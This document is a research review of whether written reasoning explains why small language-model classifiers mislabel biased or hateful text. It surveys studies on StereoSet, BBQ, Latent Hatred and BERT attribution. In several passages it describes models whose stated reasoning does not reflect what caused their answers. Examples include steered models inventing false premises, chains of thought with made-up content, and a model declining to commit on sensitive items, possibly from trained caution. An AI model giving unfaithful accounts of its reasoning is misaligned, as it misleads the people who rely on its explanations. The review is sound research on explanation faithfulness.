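# Do chain-of-thought explanations show why a small classifier mislabels social-bias content?

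## What would it mean for an explanation to show why a classifier erred?

Social-bias content is text that states, implies or reinforces a prejudice or stereotype about a social group. Online platforms and researchers use language models to find it because there is far too much text for people to read. A program that sorts text into categories is called a classifier, and classifiers miss some biased posts and flag some harmless ones. Many language models can also write out reasoning before they answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. Whether this reasoning shows the cause of a wrong label is an open question. No published study appears to test this directly on a small classifier of social bias, so the evidence has to come from related work on stereotype and hate-speech detection, on models that are themselves biased, and on machine explanations in general.

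### The task, the classifiers and the data

In the simplest form of the task, a classifier takes one text and labels it "biased" or "harmless". A false negative is a biased text labeled harmless, and a false positive is a harmless text labeled biased. People decide which label counts as correct, usually by a majority vote among a few paid annotators, who can also be wrong and who work from differing definitions. *xList-Hate* (Girón, Miralles and colleagues, 2026) describes hate speech as a bundle of factors that laws, platform policies and academic guidelines combine in different ways, so a classifier trained on one dataset tends to learn that dataset's definition.

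Much of the difficulty comes from what a text implies without saying. *Social Bias Frames* (Sap, Gabriel and colleagues, 2019) gives the example "We shouldn't lower our standards to hire more women." The sentence contains no insult or slur, but most listeners will take it to imply that women candidates are less qualified.

One of the two kinds of small classifier used for this work is the fine-tuned encoder, of which BERT is the best known. *BERT* (2018), the paper that introduced it, describes versions with 110 million and 340 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network. The network first learns general patterns from unlabelled text, and training on labelled examples then adjusts all its parameters for one task. To label a post, the encoder turns the words into lists of numbers, and a final layer converts one of those lists into a probability for each label. The encoder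 outputs only these probabilities, not sentences, so nobody can ask it for its reasons.

People still use encoders because they are fast and cheap. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (Roitman, 2026) reports that specialised decision models take 10 to 70 milliseconds per decision, while a large generative model takes half a second to five seconds and can cost 40 to 400 times as much. Encoders are not always less accurate, either. In *Efficient Toxicity Detection in Gaming Chats* (2025), a fine-tuned DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, reached 94.3% accuracy and beat the large commercial models at less than a 260th of their cost, though the large models labelled only 100 of the 654 test messages.

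The other sort is a small generative model, here meaning one with up to about 13 billion parameters, that gets its instructions in a prompt. It writes text piece by piece, and the label is part of that text. Tian, Dige and colleagues (2023), in *On The Role of Reasoning in the Identification of Subtle Stereotypes*, used three models of this size (Vicuna-13B, Llama-2-Chat-13B and Mistral-7B) alongside larger ones to decide whether a sentence reinforces a stereotype. Such a model can also produce an explanation on request.

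Four datasets recur in this research. One of them, Social Bias Frames, contains 44,671 posts from Reddit, Twitter and hate sites. Three annotators per post recorded whether it was offensive, whether its author seemed to intend offence and which group it targeted. They also wrote a short, plain sentence stating the stereotype it implied. Pairs of annotators agreed on offensiveness 76% of the time, so the "right answer" is sometimes disputed.

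*Latent Hatred* (ElSherief, Ziems and colleagues, 2021) focuses on implicit hate, coded or indirect language that disparages a protected group. Its tweets come from the accounts of prominent US hate groups, after a filter removed openly abusive tweets. Of the 19,112 tweets with an agreed label, 4,909 were implicitly hateful. The researchers sorted these into six types, such as irony and white grievance, and again had annotators write out what each tweet implied.

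StereoSet and BBQ instead measure whether a model is itself biased. *StereoSet* (Nadeem, Bethke and Reddy, 2020) collects 16,995 sets of three continuations for a given context, one stereotypical, one anti-stereotypical and one unrelated, covering gender, profession, race and religion. By its measure, a model is biased if it consistently assigns a higher probability to the stereotype than to the anti-stereotype. Tian and colleagues turned half of StereoSet into a detection task by dropping the anti-stereotypes and having models distinguish stereotypes from unrelated sentences. But one of the unrelated sentences is "My dog wants a walk", and a model could classify such a case correctly by detecting the change of subject, without being able to recognize stereotypes.

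*BBQ* (Parrish, Chen and colleagues, 2021) consists of 58,492 multiple-choice questions in nine categories of bias. In one, a 78-year-old and a 22-year-old are organising a book club, and the question is who was forgetful. Without further context the correct answer is "unknown", and a model that picks the 78-year-old has relied on a stereotype. A second version adds a sentence that identifies the forgetful person, in this case the 22-year-old, to test whether the model still answers correctly when the facts contradict the stereotype.

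### Who writes the explanation, and with what access

A label's decision basis is the input features and internal processing that caused it. An explanation is supposed to describe that basis, and how well it can do so depends on where it comes from.

In a chain of thought, the model writes its reasoning before the label. That reasoning becomes part of the input from which the model produces the label, so it can affect which label the model chooses. Ye and Durrett (2022), in *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning*, call this order explain-then-predict.

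If a model gives its label before its reasons, the reasons are a post-hoc explanation and cannot have influenced the label. Tian and colleagues designed their prompts around this concern. They cite earlier work in which models, told to justify "yes" and then "no" to the same question, gave supporting reasons for both.

Even when a model writes its reasoning before its answer, the reasoning may not determine the answer. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, studied five models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters on yes-or-no tasks, one of which was to judge whether a social interaction is acceptable. They recorded each model's internal activations just before the reasoning began and checked whether a simple linear test could predict the final answer from them. On the social task, the test scored at least 0.993 for every model on a scale (known as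 AUC) where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On a logic task, where written reasoning helped accuracy more, scores ranged from 0.69 to 0.88. Four of the five models were slightly more accurate on the social task without written reasoning.

Predicting an answer from activations does not prove that the model uses the same information, because a model can encode information it does not use (Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch, 2024, *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP*). Cox and colleagues therefore also pushed the activations along the direction they had found, which flipped answers more often than equally large pushes in unrelated directions. Judging acceptability is similar to spotting bias, though not the same, and the models they tested are close in size to the classifiers considered here. A small prompted classifier's label may therefore well be largely settled before the first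 word of reasoning appears.

A chain of thought and a post-hoc account by the same model are both self-explanations. The argument for giving them special weight rests on privileged access. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) formulates this as the hypothesis that a model, suitably prompted, can draw on internal variables that an outside observer could not reliably recover from its behaviour. There is decent evidence that self-explanations have some advantage. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) measures simulatability, which is how much an explanation helps an observer predict the model's answers on other inputs. Self-explanations helped more than explanations written by a different model that had given the same answer, even when the other model was stronger. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) also reports an advantage for self-explainers, but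 finds that models often lack the skill until they are trained in it.

Other results count against privileged access. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey that calls the overall picture mixed, reports that models' judgments of whether sentences were grammatical tracked the probabilities they themselves assigned to those sentences no better than they tracked other models' probabilities. The survey also recalls Nisbett and Wilson's 1977 experiments, in which people confidently gave reasons for their choices that were demonstrably not the causes. If models have privileged access, it seems partial, and a small classifier used without further training probably has little of it.

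To get an outside explanation, someone gives a separate large language model the post and the classifier's label and asks what went wrong. Lyu and colleagues call this black-box access, which covers only the classifier's inputs and outputs, whereas white-box access also includes its internals. For a fine-tuned encoder, any explanation written in sentences has to come from outside. The usual alternative is an attribution method such as LIME or SHAP, which scores each word by its apparent influence on the label. The outside model can be given these scores as extra evidence. Without them, it has only the post, the label and whatever it learned in training about how classifiers behave.

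### Four things an explanation can get right

Suppose a town has a prejudice against musicians, and a classifier there labels posts as biased or harmless. In its training data, the word "accordion" appeared mostly in insults. The classifier has learned only to label posts containing that word as biased and all others as harmless.

| Post | Correct label | Classifier's label |
|---|---|---|
| The new neighbours play the accordion, so hide the good biscuits. | biased | biased |
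| The new neighbours play the accordion, so invite them to the party. | harmless | biased |
| The new neighbours play the flute, so hide the good biscuits. | biased | harmless |

Suppose the label for the first post comes with the explanation "The post implies that accordion players steal food." The label is right, and the explanation is true of the text. It also agrees with the label, because a post that implies this is biased. But the explanation is wrong about why the classifier chose that label, since the classifier would have given the same label to a post praising accordions.

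The other two rows show this. Each is a counterfactual edit, which changes one feature of the input and keeps the rest the same to see whether the label changes. Removing the insinuation about biscuits doesn't change the label, but swapping the instrument does.

The fourth property, which is missing here, is faithfulness. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) define a faithful explanation as one that accurately reflects the model's reasoning process. They distinguish this from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. In the accordion town, "The post contains the word 'accordion'" is the faithful explanation, but most readers would think it a silly reason. They would find the sentence about stolen food plausible even though it is unfaithful.

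Ye and Durrett measured three of the four properties on models much larger than the classifiers considered here. One of their tasks was a set of artificial puzzles, each solvable by combining two sentences from a short text. When InstructGPT, an early instruction-following version of GPT-3, answered first and explained afterwards, 95.2% of its explanations agreed with its answer, but only 51.6% were true of the text, and 54.8% of the answers were right. Agreement with the label is evidently the easiest of the three to achieve. The study did not measure the fourth property, faithfulness, which cannot be determined by checking explanations against the text.

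Jacovi and Goldberg go further, arguing that people should not judge faithfulness by reading explanations at all, because a reader who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. They add that an explanation can be useful without being faithful. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust predictions with highlighted punctuation and would make better decisions, even though the highlights did not reflect what the model had relied on.

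According to Jacovi and Goldberg, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because people act on it. In their example, a judge reads a prediction of reoffending and assumes the accompanying reasons are the real ones. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, notes that users also tend to assume a chain of thought shows how the model reached its answer, and cites substantial evidence that it often does not. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026), which still uses Jacovi and Goldberg's definition, calls explanations unconnected to the decision a "fabricated paper trail".

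Any explanation simplifies, so it will deviate from the model's processing somewhere. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want researchers to measure how faithful explanations are for particular models, tasks and inputs, rather than require them to be perfectly faithful.

### Why errors are a special case

The third post in the table is a false negative. The first post carries the same hint of prejudice, but the classifier labelled it biased. The word "flute" made the difference. If asked why the classifier missed the third post, a capable language model would likely reply, "The prejudice is only hinted at. The post never says that flute players steal, and the classifier failed to pick up the implication." Most of this reply is correct, and it sounds like a diagnosis, but it does not explain why the classifier labelled the two posts differently.

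The reply explains why the text is biased, not why the classifier missed it. *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2022) formalizes this distinction. Let *f* be the function that assigns every text *X* its correct label, and *g* the function the model has learned. The model errs wherever *f*(*X*) ≠ *g*(*X*). A text's meaning, insinuations and target help determine the correct label, *f*(*X*), but an explanation of an error has to address *g*, specifically how it differs from *f* at *X*.

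When the label is right, *f* and *g* agree, and a good account of why the text is biased may also describe the classifier. When the label is wrong, that account no longer fits. The features that make the flute post biased did not lead the classifier to label it biased, so even a perceptive list of them does not identify the cause of the error. Asking "Why did you miss the bias in this post?" adds to the confusion, because the explainer learns from the question that the post is biased, which the classifier's own decision did not reflect. Any competent reader can then write a fluent answer by finding the bias and adding that the classifier overlooked it.

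The datasets also make it easy to confuse explaining what is wrong with a post with explaining why a classifier mislabeled it. The implied statements in Social Bias Frames and Latent Hatred are people's explanations of what is wrong with a post. Scoring a model's explanation against them shows whether the model, or its explainer, can read the post as an annotator would. Jacovi and Goldberg object to judging faithfulness this way. They argue that a method should explain wrong predictions just as well as right ones, and that human labels bring in people's ideas of what the model should have done.

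Word highlights can be misread in the same way. In *HateXplain*, Mathew, Saha and colleagues (2020) asked annotators to mark the words that justified their label, then compared these with the words that LIME identified as important to several classifiers. In one antisemitic post, BERT gave weight to several of the words the annotators had marked, but it labelled the post offensive, whereas they had labelled it hate speech. Someone who saw only the highlights would conclude that BERT had recognised the post as hate speech.

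A chain of thought can mislead more subtly, because it does lead up to the wrong label and often contains a visible mistake, but that mistake may not have caused the error. Cox and colleagues asked a model a question about the footballer Lionel Messi. Left to itself, the model stated a true premise and answered correctly. When the researchers pushed its activations towards the wrong answer, it supported that answer by claiming in its chain of thought that Messi is a basketball player. The model had stated the premise correctly without the push, but a reader with only the second chain of thought would conclude that it did not know who Messi was. Nobody pushes a deployed classifier's activations in this way, but a word like "accordion" could have the same effect, and the chain of thought would look no different.

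## How is written reasoning used to diagnose mistakes in spotting social bias?

To find out why a language model mislabels biased text, researchers often read the reasoning it wrote. They prompt the model to analyse a text and then give a label in a fixed format, so that a program can extract it. They compare the model's labels with the annotators' and collect the ones that differ. Then they read the reasoning for each wrong label, look for the point where it goes wrong, and name that as the cause.

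The last step assumes that the flaw a reader finds in the reasoning also produced the label. Studies that use the method rarely test this. The earlier steps also affect the diagnosis, because the prompt and the scoring rule determine which answers count as errors and what reasoning there is to read.

### An early attempt with small models

In *Can Instruction Fine-Tuned Language Models Identify Social Bias through Prompting?*, Dige, Tian and colleagues (2023) tried this kind of prompting on models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. They turned BBQ, the multiple-choice test of stereotyping, into short exchanges in which a person describes a situation and asks a question, and an assistant answers. The correct label was "biased" when the description didn't give enough information to answer the question but the assistant named one of the people anyway, and "not biased" when the description did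 give enough information and the assistant answered correctly.

In one exchange, a person has seen someone with tattoos and someone without at a courthouse, and asks which was a criminal. The assistant picks the one with tattoos. Alpaca 7B, a version of Meta's LLaMA model trained to follow instructions, labelled this answer biased and explained that people with tattoos can seem more rebellious or dangerous.

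Most results were much worse. Across eight prompts and three model families (LLaMA, Alpaca and Koala), the best accuracy was 56.7%, where guessing would give 50%. Alpaca 7B reached it with a prompt that listed the types of bias and asked for reasons. The same model did no better than chance with the two prompts that asked it to think step by step before answering. The task also had a shortcut, because BBQ settles a question by adding a sentence to the description. A program that only counted words could probably have scored higher than any of the models.

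Dige and colleagues concluded that asking for reasons helped. But in the successful outputs they print, Alpaca gives the label before the reasons, so the reasons cannot have influenced the label. Any benefit must have come from the wording of the request. Some outputs contained no label. For example, when one exchange mentioned two people consoling a friend after a break-up, Alpaca 13B wrote a message of sympathy instead.

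A model this close to guessing is a poor subject for diagnosis, because many of its correct labels are probably luck and it can write fluent reasons for the lucky ones too.

### Reasoning before the label

A model that labels first can then produce reasons for whichever label it gave. Jung, Welleck and colleagues (2022) used this tendency in *Maieutic Prompting*. They prompted GPT-3 to justify both "true" and "false" for the same statement, then used a logic solver to find the most consistent set of claims among the results. For instance, when prompted to defend the claim that a war cannot end in a tie, GPT-3 wrote that there is always a victor and a loser. It also accepted both that one comes before zero and that one comes after zero.

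Even the explanations that the solver accepted were a poor guide to errors. When the method answered a question wrongly, human judges still rated 42% of the accepted explanations as entirely factual. Many of these questions had no clear-cut answer, and the explanations gave convincing reasons for the wrong one.

Tian and colleagues suspected that the same thing happens when models look for stereotypes. In one example, they gave Llama-2-Chat-70B a sentence describing Africa as large and poor, followed by the unrelated sentence "Birds are very good listeners." They told the model to begin its answer with "yes" or "no". It said "yes", then explained that the remark about birds presented African people as inferior and as having a special connection to nature.

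They compared three prompts to test whether reasoning first would help. Each had two stages, an analysis and then a choice between "reinforces stereotypes", "does not reinforce stereotypes" and "not enough information". In Jump-to-Conclusion, the analysis had to open with "yes" or "no". In Analyze-Only, the model had to complete a thorough analysis before stating any answer. Analyze-and-Summarize added a one-sentence summary of the analysis just before the final choice.

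Jump-to-Conclusion did not remove reasoning altogether. The model could keep writing after its "yes" or "no", and that text was still in the conversation when it made its final choice. In the bird example, Llama-2-Chat-70B abandoned its "yes" and chose "not enough information".

The researchers generated five answers to every item, each with its own reasoning, or trace. They discarded answers that were undecided or that their program could not read, and took a majority vote among the rest. Coverage is the share of items with at least one usable answer, and accuracy is the share of those items that the model labelled correctly. Multiplying the two gives a weighted accuracy, which treats every item without a usable answer as an error:

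| Model | Jump-to-Conclusion | Analyze-Only | Analyze-and-Summarize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 63.0% | 65.9% | 66.1% |
| Vicuna-33B | 62.3% | 68.2% | 77.0% |
| Llama-2-Chat-13B | 50.5% | 40.5% | 59.7% |
| Llama-2-Chat-70B | 64.4% | 62.3% | 73.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 64.5% | 14.7% | 52.1% |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 58.6% | 86.5% | 83.9% |

*Using Chain-of-Thought Prompting for Interpretable Recognition of Social Bias* (Tian, Dige and colleagues, 2023), an earlier workshop version of the study, covered only the Vicuna and Llama models and concluded that reasoning improved performance far more than extra size did. Results were more mixed for the Mistral models, which the researchers added later. Reasoning raised the large Mixtral-8x22B from 58.6% to 86.5%, largely because the model called most items harmless without it. The small Mistral-7B fell from 64.5% to 14.7% with analysis alone, and to 52.1%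 with a summary.

Mistral-7B's collapse is weak evidence about its judgement, however. With Analyze-Only, its coverage was just 17.4% because it often failed to put its answer in the required format, so most of the "errors" counted by weighted accuracy would be formatting failures. When it did give a usable answer, it was right 84.8% of the time, compared with 76.9% for Jump-to-Conclusion. Those items may have been easier than the rest, so the higher figure doesn't prove that reasoning helped.

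Writing out the reasoning did not reliably improve the labels from the three models, out of six, that count as small classifiers here. Compared with Jump-to-Conclusion, each model's better reasoning prompt raised the score by 3.1 points for Vicuna-13B and 9.2 for Llama-2-Chat-13B, but lowered it by 12.4 for Mistral-7B.

Voting also makes the reasoning harder to interpret. If three traces conclude that a sentence reinforces a stereotype and two conclude that it doesn't, a reader who sees only one of the three will think the decision was more settled than it was. Using a single trace avoids this problem but often produces no label to explain. When Tian and colleagues generated only one answer per item, coverage with the summary prompt was 37.1% for Vicuna-13B and 28.7% for Mistral-7B.

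### Whether the label follows from the reasoning

The researchers then checked by hand whether the models' answers followed from their reasoning, using a random sample of 100 traces per model. With Analyze-Only, the answer followed from the analysis in 63% (Vicuna-13B) to 89% (Mixtral-8x22B) of traces. With Analyze-and-Summarize, the analysis, summary and answer all agreed in 66% to 99% of traces. Llama-2-Chat-13B scored lowest, mostly because it tended to choose "not enough information" after its analysis and summary had reached a conclusion.

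Tian and colleagues take this agreement as evidence that reasoning makes a model's decisions more transparent, even when the decisions are wrong. They suggest that a human reviewer could read a trace to see why the model flagged a text. But the check compares two parts of the model's output, and neither shows what caused the label.

If the accordion classifier could write, it might produce a paragraph about stolen food with every "biased" label, so its reasoning and labels would always agree. The same could happen in any model whose answer is largely fixed before it starts writing, which seemed true of the small models that Cox and colleagues tested on social judgements.

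Disagreement between the analysis and the answer is more informative. If an analysis concludes that a sentence is a stereotype and the model then answers that it isn't, the stated reasons cannot fully explain the answer. Between 11% and 37% of the Analyze-Only traces fail as explanations by this standard, which can be applied without examining the model's internals.

The share of mismatches may well be higher among wrong answers, which are the ones that matter for diagnosis, because when the analysis is right but the answer doesn't follow from it, the answer will usually be wrong or undecided. The researchers sampled from all traces and did not report agreement for errors separately.

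In one such mistake that the researchers print, Vicuna-33B analysed a sentence about the dangers facing women in Afghanistan and found several harmful generalisations. Its summary repeated that the sentence might reinforce stereotypes, but it then chose "does not reinforce stereotypes". The researchers comment that the model falters at the final stage. This is accurate, but nothing in the trace shows why it does.

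In another case, Llama-2-Chat-70B analysed the claim that Italians are very religious, calling it a sweeping generalisation and recommending getting to know individual Italians. In its summary, the model then described the claim itself as avoiding generalisations and encouraging people to learn about individuals. It had apparently mixed up the sentence it was judging with its own commentary. This diagnosis is more convincing because the misplaced words appear in the trace, though that doesn't prove the mix-up caused the label.

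### Three readings of one mistake

In the study's main example of a diagnosed error, StereoSet pairs "I met a company of men from Norway" with "The people ski everywhere" and labels the pair as reinforcing a stereotype. Llama-2-Chat-70B, a much larger model than the small classifiers considered here, chose "not enough information".

The model's analysis was that the sentence did not contain enough information to decide, and that skiing is popular in Norway but not all Norwegians ski. It ended with advice to avoid assumptions based on nationality and to respect individuals.

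Tian and colleagues diagnose a failed inference. The model's written reasoning included the fact that not all Norwegians ski, but did not connect it with the sentence, which implies that they all do. If this diagnosis is right, the model missed one step, and a prompt that made it spell out what the sentence implies might fix the problem.

Trained caution could also explain the answer. Meta tuned Llama-2-Chat with human feedback, which can teach a model to avoid taking a position on sensitive subjects such as nationality. The closing advice about respect looks like a stock phrase, and the model wrote very similar advice about a Hispanic neighbour and about people from Bangladesh. The 13-billion-parameter version's tendency to decline to answer after reaching a conclusion also suggests caution. If caution produced the answer, the remarks about skiing had little effect on it, and a better reasoning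 prompt might not help.

The label itself may also be doubtful. StereoSet labels "The people ski everywhere" a stereotype, but someone could say this after a trip to Norway because they saw a lot of skiing. The sentence generalises, but whether it reinforces a stereotype depends on how broadly one defines the term. Tian and colleagues acknowledge that StereoSet contains poorly constructed and mislabelled items. Another of their examples, also labelled a stereotype, describes a hotel Bible as a thick book with leather and gilded pages. Vicuna-33B did not agree with that label, which they attribute to muddled reasoning, but many people would agree with the model's answer.

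The skiing trace fits all three interpretations. The remark that not all Norwegians ski could be a premise that the model failed to use, a polite disclaimer, or a fair reason for wanting more context. Reading the trace more carefully won't show which is right, because the model would write roughly the same words in each case.

Other evidence could distinguish between these possible causes. If the model missed an inference, adding "I mean all Norwegians" to the text should change its answer. If its training made it cautious, a version without that training should commit to an answer more often. If the label is doubtful, new annotators should disagree about it. Tian and colleagues did none of these tests, so their diagnosis remains a reasonable hypothesis. Testing for hidden caution takes some care because a model's explanation can omit it.

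Under majority voting, the researchers discard "not enough information" answers rather than counting them as wrong. Such an answer lowers the weighted accuracy only if none of the other four attempts produces a usable label. So the study's main example of a diagnosed error might not have counted as an error in its results.

### Reading and correcting at scale

More recent studies have automated this work because a person can read only so many traces. *Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning* (2026) examined models that show gender bias in their own answers. Three of its authors coded 257 chains of thought for seven behaviours, such as logical coherence and explicit bias, and used classifiers to code another 27,308. Many biased answers came from chains with no openly biased statement. Models with 7 to 8 billion parameters reasoned correctly less often than models with 32 billion.

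In *BiasTrace*, Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) similarly studied the reasoning traces of models answering BBQ questions. They developed a list of behaviours from a few dozen traces, then used a large language model to identify those behaviours in 250,976 traces. For two models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, the best predictor of a stereotyped answer was "overthinking", which includes repeated doubt and returning to the same options more than three times.

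Large numbers make such patterns reliable, but they don't show that overthinking causes biased answers, because a confusing question could lead to both. Ramineni and colleagues note that a chain of thought may not reflect a model's internal computation, and they treat it as a source of hypotheses. Both studies concern models that give biased answers, which is a different failure from mislabelling someone else's text.

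*Sledgehammer or Scalpel?* (Wang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) automates the diagnosis of mistakes in detecting implicit hate speech. Part of the system handles comments whose meaning depends on missing context. On English data, GPT-4 labels a comment using written guidelines and cites the ones it relied on. A second prompt, the "Reflector", compares this reasoning with the correct label, classifies the error as a misunderstanding or a faulty guideline, and proposes an edit. The system then relabels the comment and accepts the edit if the new label is correct.

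The retry is better than reading the trace alone because it checks whether the proposed remedy changes the outcome, but it is still a weak test of the diagnosis. The Reflector has the correct label, and almost any edit that pushes the model towards that label will pass, whether or not it addresses what went wrong. Wang and colleagues added an "Inspector" to reject edits that fit only one comment, which guards against the crudest cases.

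Badhe and Tiwari (2026), in *Why Policy Prompts Are Not Enough*, use a stricter check. Their system, LEDGER, leaves both the model and its official policy unchanged and learns a list of additional rules from the model's mistakes. It tests these rules on the examples that the model got wrong and also on those it had already got right. The change in accuracy is then

(labels fixed − labels spoiled) ÷ number of examples.

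If the rules correct 12 labels out of 300 but introduce 3 new errors, for instance, accuracy rises by 3 percentage points. On three benchmarks, including Social Bias Frames and HateXplain, LEDGER raised macro-F1, a score that gives every category equal weight, by 4.2 to 11.1 points. It also cut false positives by up to 24.1 points on posts that mention particular social groups.

These results are good evidence that the rules as a whole improve the model's labels. The evidence for any single rule is weaker, because LEDGER relies on the model to cite the rule that it applied to each label. That citation is itself a self-explanation, so if the model follows one rule and cites another, LEDGER will attribute the fixed or spoiled label to the wrong rule.

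### Classifiers that supply reasons with their labels

Some developers now build the reasoning into the classifier. In *BiasGuard*, Fan, Chen and Liu (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model, just over this report's size limit for a small classifier, to reason through a set of fairness rules before giving a label. The model first identifies the group in question and what the text associates with it, then assesses the writer's attitude and applies the rules. For example, it should label a sentence harmless if the writer mentions a prejudice against Muslims only to call it ridiculous.

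The model first learned from reasoning written by a larger model. It then generated several chains of thought for each text, and the researchers trained it to prefer those that ended in the correct label over those that ended in the wrong one. This second stage rewards reasoning that leads to the correct label, whether or not it truthfully describes how the model reached that label. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that the reasoning "is not verifiable".

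BiasGuard had the highest accuracy on three of five datasets, but not on Social Bias Frames, where it scored 74.0%. An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model scored 88.0% on that dataset with the fairness rules in its prompt and 56.8% without them. Clear criteria can evidently make a small model much more accurate. This also suggests that some of the model's earlier "errors" arose because it hadn't been given the definition of bias to use, a cause that might never have appeared in its reasoning.

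In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, two models with 20 and 120 billion parameters that anyone can download. The user supplies a written policy and a text, and the model returns a label and its reasoning. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), developers can review the chain of thought to understand how the model reaches its decisions. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) offers ready-made policies written as prompts for the model.

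The documentation is less consistent about how well the reasons explain a decision. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) says the model can "tell you why it made the decision it made". It also advises developers to have the model decide first and then briefly justify the decision, citing the relevant rules. A justification written after the decision is a post-hoc explanation. The model does reason before it answers, but a moderator who sees only the final output will read the justification, not that earlier reasoning.

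OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) warns that the models' chain of thought can contain made-up content, including statements that do not match the policy the model is supposed to apply. OpenAI did not directly train the chain of thought to look good, which removes one incentive for misleading reasoning but doesn't by itself make the reasoning faithful.

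The models' accuracy is respectable for their size. In one internal test, an answer counted as correct only if the model applied several policies to a text without a mistake. The two models scored 46.3% and 43.6%, slightly above the 43.2% of gpt-5-thinking, a much larger OpenAI model. But OpenAI cautions that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still perform better. Developers may therefore have to accept lower accuracy if they want a classifier that gives reasons.

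Because reasoning is slow and expensive, OpenAI runs small, fast classifiers first and sends only the content they flag to its reasoning model. If a classifier misses a biased post, the post never reaches the reasoning model, so there is no written reasoning to examine for that error.

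## What do small classifiers get wrong, and how is that known without asking them?

A classifier that outputs only a label gives no reasoning to read, so researchers sort its misclassified posts by hand, measure how much each word contributes to a label, and retrain the classifier to test suspected causes of error. They can then compare any written explanation of an error with their findings.

### What missed posts have in common

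ElSherief and colleagues trained BERT to separate the implicit hate in Latent Hatred from harmless tweets. Their best version found 73% of the hateful tweets. They then took a random sample of 100 that it had missed and noted what made each one hard to recognise:

| Feature | Share of missed tweets | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Framing of a person or group | 25% | a headline beginning "three Muslims convicted" |
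| Implied link between statements | 19% | "I like him and he's white" |
| Idiom or colloquial phrase | 17% | "infrastructure is the white man's game" |
| Coded symbol | 15% | #WPWW, short for "white pride world wide" |
| Irony | 15% | "hey kids, wanna replace white people" |
| Assumed social knowledge | 11% | a claim that people of colour "need us and not the other way around" |
| Metaphor | 7% | a mixed population described as "mongrel" |

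The shares add up to more than 100% because some tweets have several of these features.

The table describes the missed tweets, but it doesn't show why BERT missed them. Explaining that would also require knowing how common each feature is among the hateful tweets that BERT caught. If 15% of those are ironic too, irony doesn't make BERT more likely to miss a tweet.

Irony may not have been much of an obstacle. When ElSherief and colleagues broke down the results by type of hate, BERT missed only 9.3% of the tweets whose main type was irony, compared with 36.3% of those that incited violence, for instance by celebrating a hate group. But this comparison is unreliable, because the researchers had added extra tweets to three rare types, including irony, and had used another BERT classifier to find some of them. They acknowledge that tweets found this way may be easier to classify.

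A better test of a suspected cause is to remove it. Several rows of the table suggest that BERT lacked background knowledge, so the researchers gave it numerical summaries of people, groups and concepts from two public knowledge bases. Accuracy was almost unchanged, at 77.3% and 77.4% compared with 77.5% before. Missing knowledge may not have been the main problem, or the summaries may have been too crude to help. One of the knowledge bases had an entry for only about half of the tweets.

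### Group names and false positives

ElSherief and colleagues also looked at harmless tweets that BERT had flagged. Many contained group names such as "Jew" and "Black", which are common in the hateful tweets of the training data. The classifier also tended to treat any discussion of diversity as white grievance. The researchers again noticed these patterns by reading, but an earlier study had already tested the explanation about group names.

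In *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation* (2020), Kennedy, Jin and colleagues trained BERT on about 24,000 posts from Gab, a social network with a high rate of hate speech. The classifier labelled a *New York Times* sentence about ethnic hatred among Africans as hate speech, apparently because it contained the word "black".

To find out how much such words mattered, they first trained a simpler classifier that only counts words and picked out 25 group names from those to which it gave the most weight. They then measured the influence of each name on BERT with an attribution method called Sampling and Occlusion. It replaces the words around the name with alternatives suggested by a language model, so that the result doesn't depend on one particular phrase. For each version of the post, it records BERT's score for "hate" minus its score for "not hate", first with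 the name present and then with it masked. The influence of a word *w* is the average difference:

φ(*w*) = average of [score with *w* − score with *w* masked]

For example, if the score averages 1.5 with "Muslim" in the text and 0.5 without it, φ is 1, and the word has pushed BERT towards "hate". The 20 most influential words included several group names as well as slurs.

To check whether this influence led to mistakes, Kennedy and colleagues collected 12,500 *New York Times* texts containing the 25 names and assumed that all were harmless, apart from the occasional quotation. BERT flagged about 22% of them as hate.

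The simplest remedy is to delete the names before the classifier sees the text. This reduced false positives but also made BERT miss more hate, since whether a remark is hateful often depends on whom it is about. The researchers therefore left the names in and changed the training. A classifier normally learns by reducing a measure of its errors, *L*′. They made it reduce this instead:

*L* = *L*′ + α Σ φ(*w*)²

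The sum covers the group names in each post, and α sets how much they count. A classifier that relies heavily on "Muslim" now incurs a penalty, so it has to use other evidence in the text. The table gives averages over ten training runs. F1 combines the share of hateful posts that the classifier finds with the share of its "hate" labels that are right.

| Training | Hateful Gab posts found | F1 on Gab | News texts labelled correctly |
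|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66.8% | 67.9% | 77.8% |
| Names deleted | 60.1% | 63.4% | 89.8% |
| Weak penalty (α = 0.1) | 69.0% | 69.5% | 83.2% |
| Strong penalty (α = 1) | 69.4% | 66.7% | 90.1% |

With the strong penalty, BERT flagged about 10% of the news texts instead of 22%, and its F1 on Gab changed by less than the usual variation between runs. "Muslim" fell 1,855 places in the ranking of influential words, while words such as "poisoned" and "blamed" rose. With a second dataset, from the white supremacist forum Stormfront, accuracy on news texts rose from 92.3% to 95.4%.

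This is much better evidence than a count of features, because Kennedy and colleagues named a cause, weakened it, and saw the errors become less common. The news texts provided a separate check, which was needed because a classifier could have learned to keep φ low without making fewer mistakes.

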